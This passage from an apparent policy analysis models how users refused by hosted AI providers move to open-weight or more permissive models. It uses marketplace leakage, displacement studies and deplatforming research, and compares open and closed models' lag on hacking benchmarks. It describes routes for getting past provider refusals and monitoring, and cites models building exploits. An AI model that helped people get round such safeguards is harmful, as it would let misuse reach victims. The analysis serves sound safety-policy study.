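Ali and colleagues also consider a single supplier of the technology that can charge more than its costs. Its mark-up raises production costs for both the intermediary and the customers, so the intermediary survives until the underlying cost falls somewhat further. In the example with ten customers, the lower limit falls only from 0.0066 to about 0.0064. Just below the new limit, the supplier keeps its price low enough for customers to keep buying from it directly, because ten people making their own content use far more of the technology than one intermediary does.

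A cost for each additional customer changes the result much more. Think of a graphic designer who has a set of standard wedding invitations and adapts one for each couple. The designer pays ν·g(w) once and a further γ·ν·g(w) for every client, where γ (gamma) is a fraction below 1. Ali and colleagues show that this designer is in much the same position as an intermediary in the basic game with only

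C′ = C(1 + γ) / (1 + γC)

customers. If γ is 0.1, then 1,000 customers protect the designer about as well as 11 would in the basic game. The lower limit rises from 0.00006 to about 0.0055, so the designer fails at a cost level almost ninety times higher. Finding more clients barely helps, because C′ can never exceed 11 however many there are.

The intermediary does best when its fee rises with quality. Suppose customers pay α·w instead of a fixed α, with α between 0 and 1. For g(w) = w², the intermediary survives whenever

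4Cα(1 − α) ≥ 1.

The condition no longer depends on the cost level ν. Cheaper production still raises the quality that customers could make alone, but the intermediary's revenue now rises with the quality it must offer. With ten customers, any α between about 0.03 and 0.97 satisfies the condition. The prediction that cheap technology drives out middlemen therefore depends heavily on the fixed fee, as Ali and colleagues point out.

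### How well the game fits a hosted provider

In the paper, customers bypass a creator by going to an AI company. To study people who bypass the AI company instead, we have to treat the hosted provider as the intermediary and the firms that publish open weights, sell chips or rent out servers as the suppliers.

The hosted provider is a weaker intermediary than the creator, who can sell the same picture to everyone, because the provider has to compute a new answer for each request. Like the wedding designer, it incurs most of its running costs again for every client. As γ approaches 1, even 1,000 customers protect the intermediary no better than two would in the basic game.

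A host that develops its own models pays a huge one-time cost for training. In the game, scale helps because a customer who goes direct bears that kind of cost alone. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model, including a rival host, pays nothing for its training because the developer has already paid. Open weights therefore remove the part of the cost that a large customer base would be best at spreading.

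The remaining cost is that of running the model. *Beyond Release* (2025) explains that the developer bears this cost when it hosts the model, and otherwise whoever deploys the model does. Scale lowers this cost too, but in a way the game leaves out. Rented chips cost the same whether they are busy or idle, and a host with many customers can keep them busy. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) estimates that running the open-weight model Mixtral oneself is cheaper than paying for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 only above about 1.5 to 2 requests per second. For the Llama and Qwen models it tested, the break-even point was below one request per second, provided the user already had the chips. These comparisons use the hosts' list prices, so customers with discounts would need more traffic to break even.

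A household sends far fewer than one request a second, but a large company may reach that rate. *Thomson* (2026) describes an in-house system that had served more than 40 million requests since April, and reports that running GLM-5.2 on it cost 19.7% less than buying the same model from third-party hosts. Large businesses may therefore have the strongest financial reason to run their own models, and they are also the easiest customers for a regulator to find.

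Hosts also set their own prices, unlike the creators in the game. Many charge by the token, and an ordinary customer can compare that price with their own cost per token. This resembles the variation in which the intermediary's fee rises with quality, except that the number of tokens may rise faster than the quality they produce. A host can survive very cheap production if its own costs per token are even lower, but rivals limit what it can charge. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes Matt Rogers, chief executive of the company Mill, who called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" and said some open models were as good.

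*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) offers a closer fit in this respect. It models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms, pays for computing in proportion to the tokens they use, and bargains with each firm over its fee. At first, a firm's only alternative is to do without AI. Adding an open-weight model gives the firms a better alternative, so the provider has to accept lower fees, but it still chooses to spend the same amount on making its model safer. The open model therefore reduces the provider's profits, but the provider would leave the market only if the fees no longer covered its costs.

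That result is less reassuring about misuse than it may sound, because Tsoy mostly uses "safety" to mean preventing everyday errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving a customer bad legal advice, and excludes catastrophic risks. The provider spends money preventing such errors because business customers will pay more for a model that makes fewer of them. Those customers have much less reason to pay for a model that refuses other people's harmful requests. Firms that did switch to the open model would also generally end up with less safety training in total, because they would lose the provider's work.

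Customers may also stay because they have learned to use one model well. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a developer can charge a low fee at first so that a business gains experience with its model and later finds it hard to switch to a newcomer's. This works less well if the experience carries over to other models. Xu and colleagues also mention that Alibaba publishes the weights of its Qwen models and still charges businesses for running them, so a developer can give a model away and still sell hosting for it. But they consider only one newcomer with a different model, not a rival host selling the developer's own.

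Another difficulty is that all the customers in Ali and colleagues' game are identical, so they all stay or all leave, whereas real markets seldom lose all their customers at once. Tsai (2025), in *When Cutting Out the Middleman Backfires*, models wholesalers whose customers find it increasingly easy to trade directly, and tests the predictions on transactions between Turkish firms. In the model, the weakest wholesalers close, while the survivors gain market share and raise their mark-ups. If hosting followed that pattern, a few large providers could stay profitable for years while many of their former customers went elsewhere. Marketplaces also tend to lose only some of their trade.

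### What the game leaves out about harm

The game's measure of welfare adds up the gains to suppliers, the intermediary and customers, but leaves out victims. This total always rises when production gets cheaper. A fraudster who can now write better phishing emails counts as a customer who is better off, and the savings his victims lose aren't subtracted. The game can help predict when people will leave a host, but it can't measure the safety lost when they do.

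In an appendix, Tsoy extends such a calculation by subtracting the harm that consumers suffer when AI products go wrong. Surprisingly, including this harm does not always justify more spending on safety, because a safer model also reduces the firms' costs, so they sell more. If each sale still carries some harm that training cannot remove, the harm from the additional sales can outweigh the benefit of the safer model. Tsoy's calculation covers harm to the product's consumers, whereas the victims of misuse are often people who never used the model.

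### An extension with refused users

The following extension is this reference's own, not Ali and colleagues'. It keeps their game with g(w) = w² but adds some users whom the host refuses. Suppose the host recognises all of them, gives them content of quality 0 and charges them nothing. Suppose also that refused and ordinary users now both face a set-up cost, F, for going direct, which covers hardware, time and learning.

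A refused user who gives up gets nothing. One who goes direct gains 1/(4ν) from the content and pays F to get started. So refused users go direct whenever

1/(4ν) > F,

or equivalently when ν is below 1/(4F). The host's fee and its number of customers don't come into it. Nor does the quality of the host's product, because refused users can't have it.

Ordinary users can also go direct, but unlike refused users, they can use the host instead. When ν has just fallen to 1/(4F), the gain from going direct only just covers the set-up cost, so the host can keep ordinary users by offering content worth barely more than its fee. Refused users therefore leave before ordinary users do, whatever the set-up cost.

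Refused users can leave long before ordinary customers do. With a fee of 1, a set-up cost of 10 and 1,000 ordinary customers, refused users start to leave when ν drops below 0.025, but the host keeps its ordinary customers until ν is about 0.00006, some 400 times lower. At ν = 0.01, a refused user makes content of quality 50, spends 25 on it and 10 on setting up, and has a net gain of 15. The host can give its ordinary customers the same gain with content of quality 16, which costs it 2.56 out of a revenue of 1,000.

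The host's accounts would not reveal the change, because the host was earning no fees from the people it refused.

The set-up cost depends on how the user bypasses the gatekeeper, and is lowest for someone who only switches to a more permissive host. A user who values the content twice as much as an ordinary user gains four times as much by going direct, and so will accept four times the set-up cost. The people who most want to do harm are therefore likely to leave the gatekeeper before people who are only curious, who may well stop when refused.

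A biologist has the same reason to bypass the host if a classifier blocks her by mistake, but in that case the host does lose a paying customer.

The extension exaggerates the loss of safety in one important respect. It lets a refused user buy any quality they are willing to pay for, whereas a real open-weight model has a ceiling. Suppose a particular harm requires quality of at least h, the harm threshold. If the best open model falls short of h, a refused user can leave the host and still fail. If an open model can reach h, a person who values the harm at V will go ahead when V is greater than F + νh². The host's refusals then prevent the harm only if running the model well enough is too expensive or too much trouble for that person.

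## Which users leave first, and how much harm a bypassable gate still prevents

Some people will go to far more trouble than others to bypass an intermediary. Economists have studied who leaves, and why, in online marketplaces that match buyers with sellers for a commission. For example, a customer who finds a good cleaner through an app can book them privately next time and avoid the fee. Economists call this leakage because the marketplace survives but loses part of its trade.

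### Leakage from online marketplaces

*Marketplace Leakage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2024) models buyers who differ in how inconvenient they find it to buy directly from sellers. Sellers offer a lower price off the marketplace to avoid its fee. Buyers who don't mind the inconvenience accept, and the rest stay. The marketplace could keep more buyers by lowering its fee, but it would then earn less from those who would have stayed anyway, so it tolerates some leakage.

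An invented example shows how much leakage a marketplace might accept. Suppose there are 100 buyers, whose costs of leaving are spread evenly between $0 and $50, and anyone who leaves avoids the whole fee. With a $10 fee, 20 buyers leave and the marketplace collects $800. With a $25 fee, 50 leave, but the marketplace collects $1,250, more than it would with any other fee.

Hagiu and Wright also compare ways to limit leakage. A marketplace can offer extra services with each transaction, restrict messages between buyers and sellers, charge sellers for referrals, forbid lower prices elsewhere, bring in competing sellers, or hide sellers who divert too many buyers. A hosted AI provider can offer extra services too, but most of the other methods depend on controlling how buyers and sellers meet, and users can find open-weight models without a hosted provider's help.

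Leakage is hard to measure because people hide it. Xie and Zhu (2022), in *Platform Leakage*, measured it with data from China's largest app for booking delivery vans and trucks. In 2019 the app introduced a 15% commission in 33 cities for drivers who didn't pay a monthly subscription. Drivers could avoid it by having the customer cancel the booking and pay them directly. Xie and Zhu looked for cancelled jobs where GPS records showed that the driver still went to both the pick-up point and the destination. The share of jobs that leaked rose from 3.92% to 7.87%. It did not visibly change among subscribers, who paid no commission, so the commission probably caused the rise.

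More than nine in ten jobs still stayed on the platform, probably because private deals are inconvenient. Xie and Zhu estimate that a typical private deal cost the driver and customer 20 to 25 yuan in hassle and lost services, while the average commission was only 16.5 yuan. Leakage was more common on expensive jobs, where the commission was higher. A later version of *Platform Leakage* adds that letting people negotiate their own prices increases leakage only when both driver and customer have bypassed the platform before.

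Trust also makes it easier for users to leave an intermediary. Gu and Zhu (2021) analysed a randomised trial on a freelance marketplace in *Trust and Disintermediation*. Giving clients more reason to trust freelancers helped the good ones get hired. But once trust was high enough, more clients and freelancers took their business off the marketplace, which offset the extra revenue. A hosted provider may face something similar when it teaches a business what AI can do and the business then moves the work to a cheaper model. The parallel is imperfect because a freelancer does the same work on or off the marketplace, while an open-weight model is a different and often weaker product.

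Leakage varies widely between platforms. Christmann and Rösch (2025), in *Platforms, Information Asymmetry and Leakage*, cite estimates of 5% for a Russian cleaning service and 24% for a European one. Xie and Zhu mention a business case in which about 90% of the transactions that began on a freelance marketplace took place elsewhere. Averaging such figures would not predict the leakage from hosted AI.

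### When leakage helps the platform

Leakage can make a platform more profitable. *Platform Disintermediation with Repeated Transactions* (Enache and Rhodes, 2025) models buyers who need a platform to find a seller but can deal with that seller directly afterwards. The platform responds by charging more for the first transaction and less for the second. It earns more with leakage than without it if all buyers want two transactions but some care more than others about conveniences such as insurance.

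Suppose a service is worth 10 to every buyer and costs the seller 4 to provide. Booking through the platform adds 1 to that value for half the buyers and 5 for the other half. If buyers cannot leave, the platform earns the most by charging 22 for two bookings, which is the most that buyers who gain only 1 per booking will pay. After paying the seller 8, it earns 14 per buyer.

If buyers can leave, the platform can charge 17 for the first booking and 9 for the second. The less keen buyers pay 17 and then go directly to the seller, who charges them 4. The keener buyers stay and pay 26 in total, 4 more than before. The platform now earns 15.5 per buyer on average.

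Enache and Rhodes find the opposite when buyers differ only in how many transactions they want. Leakage then hurts the platform, because buyers who want a single transaction won't pay a high price for the first one. A hosted AI provider would struggle to use this pricing scheme in any case, since customers can use an open-weight model without going through the provider first.

Christmann and Rösch's argument fits AI better. They show that the option of leaving can attract more users to a platform, and that subscriptions can work better than transaction fees because the platform still gets paid when users take some business elsewhere. Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot and takes a few requests to an open model still pays $20, and costs the provider slightly less to serve.

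If those few requests are the ones the provider refused, it loses no revenue, but its refusals may have prevented nothing. The chikungunya platform that Anthropic banned worked much like this at first.

### Leaving because of a rule

People who leave to avoid a fee save at most the fee, while people who leave because the provider refused them can gain the full value of what they wanted. In the invented marketplace, where leaving costs buyers between $0 and $50, a $10 fee drives away a fifth of them. If the marketplace instead bans something worth $200 to every buyer, and they can get it elsewhere at the usual price, they will all go elsewhere for it.

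A marketplace can win back people who left over a fee by reducing it, but an AI provider can't win back people it refuses by cutting its prices. The extension of the production-cost model showed that those prices don't affect their decision. The provider can win them back by relaxing the rule, but then it no longer prevents the harm that the rule was preventing.

Leakage from a marketplace also requires two people to agree, whereas a user can switch to an open-weight model alone. Xie and Zhu estimate that drivers typically had to give customers about half of the commission they saved.

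Both kinds of users who leave may care about being watched. In the field experiment in *Measuring Seller Response to Buyer-Initiated Disintermediation*, undercover buyers asked sellers on a service platform to deal with them privately. On average, 51.7% of sellers were willing. Willingness rose by up to 21.3 percentage points when the platform could not monitor the conversation, but a larger saving on commission had no statistically significant effect.

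This gives some support to Saxe's view that providers' logs deter misuse. But more than 40% of sellers were willing to break the rules even when the platform could monitor them. They also risked much less than a criminal does, so the experiment can't show how many hackers the logs deter.

Some people who break a provider's rules have no reason to leave, because the provider rarely stops them, as in the OALABS case. Cisco Talos found that hackers still mostly use closed models. That might mean that open models are poor substitutes, or only that closed models don't refuse often enough to drive hackers away. If providers became stricter, many of these hackers might well switch to open models.

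### Why people run their own models

The best evidence on why people leave hosted AI comes from people who mostly left for ordinary reasons. *Open AI in the Wild*, the study of the forum r/LocalLLaMA, used software to sort 52,518 posts from March 2023 to January 2025 by topic, followed by a close reading of 134 much-discussed ones. Of those 134, 55 concerned what openness means and why people adopt open models.

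Many members wanted privacy and control. One used a model in therapy and ran it locally to protect patients. Another complained that a hosted model gave wildly different answers to the same prompt.

Members disagreed about whether running a model at home saves money. One calculated that processing eight billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 through the cheapest API. Another estimated that an Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years before it became cheaper than using OpenAI's models. Both could be right, since the first figure leaves out the price of the hardware. Once people own a suitable machine, they can also experiment without worrying about a growing bill.

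Others objected to refusals, calling hosted models' safety filters paternalistic. One compared a restricted model to "a dull knife that can't cut". Members used "uncensored" models, which other people had retrained to refuse less, for horror stories and erotic role-play, and defended the role-play as safer than conventional pornography.

Several things held people back from using open models. Installing one could mean working through scattered code repositories and complicated instructions. Members also found that open models handled many languages worse, and recognised that hosted models were cheaper for very long inputs.

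The study shows which motives exist but not how common each is. It covers enthusiasts, many of whom had already left. Criminals have good reason not to explain their plans on a public forum. The posts end just after DeepSeek released R1. Open models and the programs for running them have improved a great deal since, so the drawbacks probably deter fewer people now.

People who already have the hardware and skills, use AI heavily or handle sensitive data will probably leave first. Those whose work the provider keeps refusing have another reason to leave. People who only occasionally ask ordinary questions will probably leave last. Among people who mean harm, skilled and patient ones can leave as easily as hobbyists, while impulsive or unskilled ones are more likely to give up or keep trying the hosted model. A bypassable gate therefore works best against people who are less capable of doing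 harm.

### How refusing honest work drives people away

Even an accurate filter can block more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one request in 1,000 is harmful, and that a classifier blocks 95% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 950 harmful and 9,990 harmless ones, so more than 90% of the blocked requests are harmless. If it blocked only 0.03% of harmless requests, about 300 harmless requests would be blocked.

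As the blocks on biology queries showed, such mistakes mostly affect people in a few professions. Once a virologist has set up an alternative, using it for her other work takes little extra effort. The provider can then lose all of her business because of mistakes on a small share of her requests. The delivery study's finding about people who had already bypassed the intermediary is consistent with this, since experience seems to make leaving again easier.

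Harmless users who leave can also make leaving easier for everyone else. *Open AI in the Wild* describes how a forum member released a retrained model called WizardVicunaLM but couldn't afford to make larger versions. Other members donated computing power to train several sizes and shared compressed copies. Another developer built PocketPal, an app for running models on a phone, and later published its code. Criminals can use such tools without helping to build them. Refusals give people another reason to build these tools, though they would build many of them anyway for privacy or to save money.

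Honest users also make criminals harder to spot on hosts with loose rules. If only criminals used these hosts, having an account would itself be suspicious. Once virologists, novelists and security testers use them too, an investigator learns much less from an account.

A filter has to prevent enough harm to justify these drawbacks. The drawbacks alone don't mean that providers should stop refusing requests, because loosening a filter lets more harmful ones through.

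### A formula for the harm prevented

A simple formula gives a first estimate:

harm prevented = attempts × share blocked × (1 − displacement) × harm per attempt.

An "attempt" here is an attempt to do harm that would succeed if nobody blocked it. Displacement is the share of blocked attempts that succeed by another route. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 attempts and a provider that blocks 60% of those it receives.

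| Attempts that reach the provider | Attempts blocked | Displacement | Attempts prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 30% | 420 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 90% | 60 |
| 600 | 360 | 90% | 36 |

In the last row, 400 people go to an open model without trying the provider. The provider would report the same 60% success rate in all three cases, although it prevents almost twelve times as much harm in the first as in the last.

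When displacement is high, better filters achieve little. In the second row, a perfect filter would raise the number of prevented attempts from 60 to only 100. Reducing displacement from 90% to 80% would raise it to 120 with the same filter. But a provider has little control over displacement, which depends on what open models can do and how hard they are to use.

The formula can be badly wrong if it groups together people who would do very different amounts of harm. Suppose the provider blocks 60 determined people, who would each do 100 units of harm, and 540 casual ones, who would each do 1. If only the determined people find another route, displacement is 10%. The average harm per blocked attempt is 10.9 units, so the formula gives 5,886 units of harm prevented, when the provider actually prevents 540. A sensible estimate would treat the two groups, and different kinds of harm, separately.

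People who switch to a weaker model after a refusal may also do less harm than they would have done with the stronger one. They might steal from fewer victims, or need another six months, which would give defenders time to repair their systems. Counting such an attempt as a full success for the attacker would understate how much harm the refusal prevented.

The formula also leaves out the value of detection. A provider that sees an attack may be able to warn the victims, as Anthropic did in the ShinyHunters case, even if the attacker then moves to another model. The provider learns nothing about the 400 people in the last row. Refusals can also reduce detection if they push people from a monitored model to an unmonitored one.

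### Gas, bridges and platform doors

No study has measured displacement in AI by following people after a provider refuses them to see whether they go elsewhere, but other fields offer some evidence. In criminology, situational crime prevention means making a particular crime harder by changing the surroundings, and sceptics object that offenders will go elsewhere. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, tested this objection with data on suicide, because national statistics also count people who die by a different method.

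British homes once used coal gas, which contained a lot of carbon monoxide. During the 1960s and 1970s, suppliers reduced the carbon monoxide and then switched to natural gas. Clarke and Mayhew report that annual suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicides kept rising in most other European countries. Kreitman (1976) found in *The coal gas story* that deaths from gas fell in every age and sex group as the carbon monoxide content fell.

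*Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) reviews 62 studies from 26 countries. Between 1962–63 and 1970–71, gas suicides in England and Wales fell by 85% and all suicides by 33%. The increase in suicides by other methods was less than a tenth as large as the fall in gas suicides, so displacement in that period was low. A longer comparison in the same review shows a 28% increase in suicides by other methods, which would allow for considerably more displacement.

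Other countries had less encouraging results. In the Netherlands, gas suicides almost disappeared, but total suicides rose by 31%. Clarke and Mayhew (1989), in *Crime as Opportunity*, examined whether a general rise in suicide there and in Scotland had hidden the benefit of safer gas. Lim and colleagues compared thirteen places and found that, after the gas changed, other methods became more common in eight and less common in two.

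To see whether displacement explained such increases, they compared 29 restrictions on gas, pesticides, medicines and car exhaust. If everyone had switched methods, use of other methods would have risen by as much as use of the restricted method fell. They found no significant relationship between the two changes. They think unrelated trends, such as wider car ownership and more prescriptions for dangerous medicines, explain much of the rise in other methods.

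*Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) assessed 20 reviews in this field and rated 12 critically low in quality. It rated the review by Lim and colleagues moderate to high, so that review's finding deserves more weight than most. But the finding comes from comparing national trends, which cannot show what any one person would have done.

Lim and colleagues note that many suicide attempts are impulsive and that people are often discouraged when their preferred method isn't available. Some misuse of AI may be impulsive too, and refusals could prevent much of it. The analogy is weak for ransomware gangs, which plan for weeks and profit from each attack.

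The gas supply was also a much more complete gate than any AI provider, because suppliers changed the gas in nearly every home and households could not keep the old kind. A closer comparison is a barrier on one bridge when other bridges have none. Lim and colleagues cite research in which barriers reduced deaths by 86% at the protected sites, while deaths rose by 44% at other sites and fell by 28% overall. If all three figures describe the same group of deaths, about two-fifths of the deaths prevented at the protected sites happened at the other sites instead.

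That is a lot of displacement, but the barriers still saved many lives. Steeg and colleagues also report that screen doors on railway platforms reduced deaths with no sign of displacement to other stations, although few studies have checked for it.

### What happened after platforms banned communities

Social media bans are more like AI refusals, because the people affected often have another service to use. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, followed two communities that set up their own websites after Reddit restricted or banned them. One supported Donald Trump, and the other was for "incels", men who blame women or society for their lack of a partner. In the 120 days after the move, daily posts were about 55% below their earlier average in the Trump community and 73% below it in the incel community. If posts are a fair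 measure of harm, about 45% and 27% of the harm, respectively, moved to the new sites.

The people who moved had been more active than typical members. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues matched 8,651 users of the new Trump site to Reddit accounts with the same name. These users had written an average of 127 posts on Reddit during the previous 120 days, compared with 37 for the community as a whole. Among the incels, the averages were 320 and 20. This fits the expectation that the keenest users are the most willing to put up with the trouble of moving.

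The typical matched user posted less on the new site than on Reddit, and those who had been most active on Reddit posted only about a quarter as much as before. Some of that drop would have happened anyway, because people chosen for being unusually active in one period tend to be closer to average in the next.

The Trump community did become more hostile. Among posts mentioning its usual targets, the share that an automated test rated as toxic rose by 42% just after the move. The incels' posts showed no significant change. A gate can therefore reduce the number of attempts while making the remaining ones worse, and an estimate that assumes constant harm per attempt would miss this.

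A later study found almost complete displacement. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with the American far right. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) compared Parler users with similar people who used other fringe sites, using data from people who had agreed to let a company track their browsing. While Parler was offline, its mobile users' chance of visiting it on a given day fell by 17.6 percentage points, but their chance of visiting another fringe site rose by 15.9 points. Their overall use of fringe sites did not fall significantly.

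Differences in what the two studies measured may explain part of the contrast. The Reddit study counted posts on one new site per community, so it missed people who went elsewhere or only read, while the Parler study counted visits to many sites. Parler's users also had several existing alternatives, including Gab and Rumble, whereas the Reddit communities had to build new sites and persuade members to join.

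Open-weight models are more like Gab and Rumble in this respect, because they already exist when a provider refuses someone. They may be even easier to switch to, since a person can use a model without waiting for friends or an audience to move too. But visiting Gab is free and takes a few seconds, while running a strong model takes money or effort. Switching to another host is nearly as easy as switching social networks, so displacement to other hosts could be close to what happened with Parler. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) also found that closing a major site for sexual deepfakes mostly moved the activity elsewhere.

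People banned from a platform may commit more fully to the alternative. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) examined Gettr, another network popular with the far right. Users banned from Twitter were five times as active on Gettr as those who still used both, and were more likely to stay. The banned users may have been keener to begin with. But if banning someone does increase their use of the alternative, closing an AI user's account could cause more displacement than refusing a single request.

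Some people take a ban as a chance to leave a fringe movement. *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (2025) studied a Reddit forum for people trying to leave misogynist communities. After Reddit banned two such communities, the forum gained an estimated 46 additional users from one and 21 from the other. The numbers are small, and nobody has shown that AI refusals have a similar effect.

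Some signs that AI users have moved to another model can also be misleading. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) examined Voat, a rival site, after Reddit acted against several communities. Activity on Voat and talk about moving there did not always change together, and neither could show whether particular people had moved. Downloads of uncensored models and forum complaints about refusals cannot show this either. Even the provider sees only that someone has stopped asking, which could mean that they gave up or found another model.

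## How close open models are, what they cost and who uses them

People refused by a hosted provider can turn to an open-weight model, but they may still fail because the model isn't good enough or costs too much to run well. Researchers usually describe the difference in quality as a capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates since 2025 range from three to ten months, and much of the disagreement comes from how people measure the lag.

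### Measuring the lag

Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best open model was on average four months behind the state of the art between 1 January and 28 May 2026. They compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. For each day, they measured the lag from the last date on which no model had been significantly better than that day's best open model. Epoch AI, the research organisation that produces the index, had put the lag at three months in October 2025, but that was an average going back to January 2023, so the two figures don't show much of a trend.

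The Chinese company Moonshot, for example, released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's data, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which Google released on 18 November 2025. On those scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind at release. But the scores are uncertain, and Edwards and Emberson count an open model as having caught up if it wins in at least 5% of their resampled results. Noisier data therefore makes the lag look shorter. If they required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag would be six months instead of four.

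The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open models lag behind the frontier by comparing the release dates of models that perform similarly on its own hacking tests. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier.

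The open models did worse on long attacks. One of AISI's simulated company networks takes 32 steps to break through, about 20 hours of work for a human expert. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best closed models at hacking. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it couldn't hack the next machine or because it lost track of a long task.

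Epoch AI also has a hacking index, built from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives a score of 160 for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which came out in August 2026. That is above GPT-5.4 from March (157) and just below GPT-5.5 from April (162), although some of the scores rest on only a few tests. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) puts the lag in October at six to seven months.

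This looks worse for open models than AISI's estimate, partly because of when the lag was measured. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Closed models first passed 160 in April, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in mid-August, so a hacker who wanted that level of ability without a gatekeeper waited about four months, not six or seven.

### Private tests and unreleased models

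The measured gap between open and closed models can depend more on the benchmark than on the date. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, reports in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, slightly more than Opus 4.8. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 78.0% for GPT-5.5.

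GPQA Diamond has become so easy that it no longer separates good models from very good ones. Developers can also train their models towards public tests, deliberately or not, and Epoch suspects that open-model developers do this more aggressively. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, which would mean a lag of two months at most, but CAISI found GLM-5.2 well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Rough estimates from the first half of 2026 put the lag at eight to ten months on private benchmarks, compared with four to six on public ones.

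Real work may resemble the private tests more closely. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026) found that the open model Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on their selection of benchmarks, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work. They attribute this preference partly to Anthropic's better tools, such as Claude Code, which don't come with a downloaded model.

Cloutier and colleagues think open models are catching up faster. An open model took about eight and a half months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Open models then took 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5 and six months to match GPT-5.2, the first strong models for agent work. Cloutier and colleagues say the catch-up time halves with each generation of models, but they base this on only three generations, and they chose which models and tests defined each one.

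| Estimate | What it covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, average since January 2023 | 3 |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, 2025 tests | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 |
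| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, counted back from October | 6 to 7 |

None of these estimates counts closed models that developers have finished but not released. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, and Cloutier and colleagues guess that about 114 days passed between the end of Mythos's training and the launch of Fable. Open developers are therefore further behind closed ones than the table suggests. The extra lag matters less for misuse, because criminals can't use unreleased models. It matters to defenders if the developer gives them early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

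### Why the lag doesn't settle the matter

Open models can cause a particular harm once one of them passes the capability threshold for it, however far they lag behind closed models. A short lag is harmless if neither kind of model has reached that threshold.

Suppose a certain kind of attack needs a score of 160 on Epoch's hacking index. Closed models could do it from April 2026, and their providers could prevent some attacks by refusing to help. From August, GLM-5.3 could do it too. The best closed models scored 171 by October, and Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on the general index in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Open models may well have fallen further behind closed ones, but anyone who had downloaded GLM-5.3 could still use it for the attack. If the attack needs a score of 170, providers can still prevent some attacks by refusing to help.

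The lag is therefore roughly how long a gate lasts once closed models have passed a capability threshold. A steady four-month lag gives no permanent protection, because open models cross each threshold about four months after a closed model first does, provided that open developers keep up and keep publishing.

An open model can be dangerous without matching the closed model that first caused alarm. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April because it could build complete exploits by itself. GLM-5.3 still scores five points lower on Epoch's hacking index, but Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it has strong abilities of the same kind. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so their conclusion deserves some caution. Independent researchers also found the model dangerous. In *AI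 can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used it to attack Firefox successfully for about $1,000 of computing.

A better closed model can also help by raising how capable a model attackers need. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Once a company fixes a flaw and its customers install the fix, an attacker needs a model good enough to find a different one. This helps much less with harms that, unlike software flaws, can't be patched.

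Nobody knows exactly where most thresholds lie, and many harms don't have a sharp one. A slightly better model might help a slightly less skilled fraudster or save an expert a few hours. Even then, the useful comparison is between what that person can do with an open model and what they could do without AI, regardless of the best closed model's score.

### What a run costs

In AISI's price comparison, a 100-million-token run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI didn't run the open models on the developers' own services, so its real costs may have differed.

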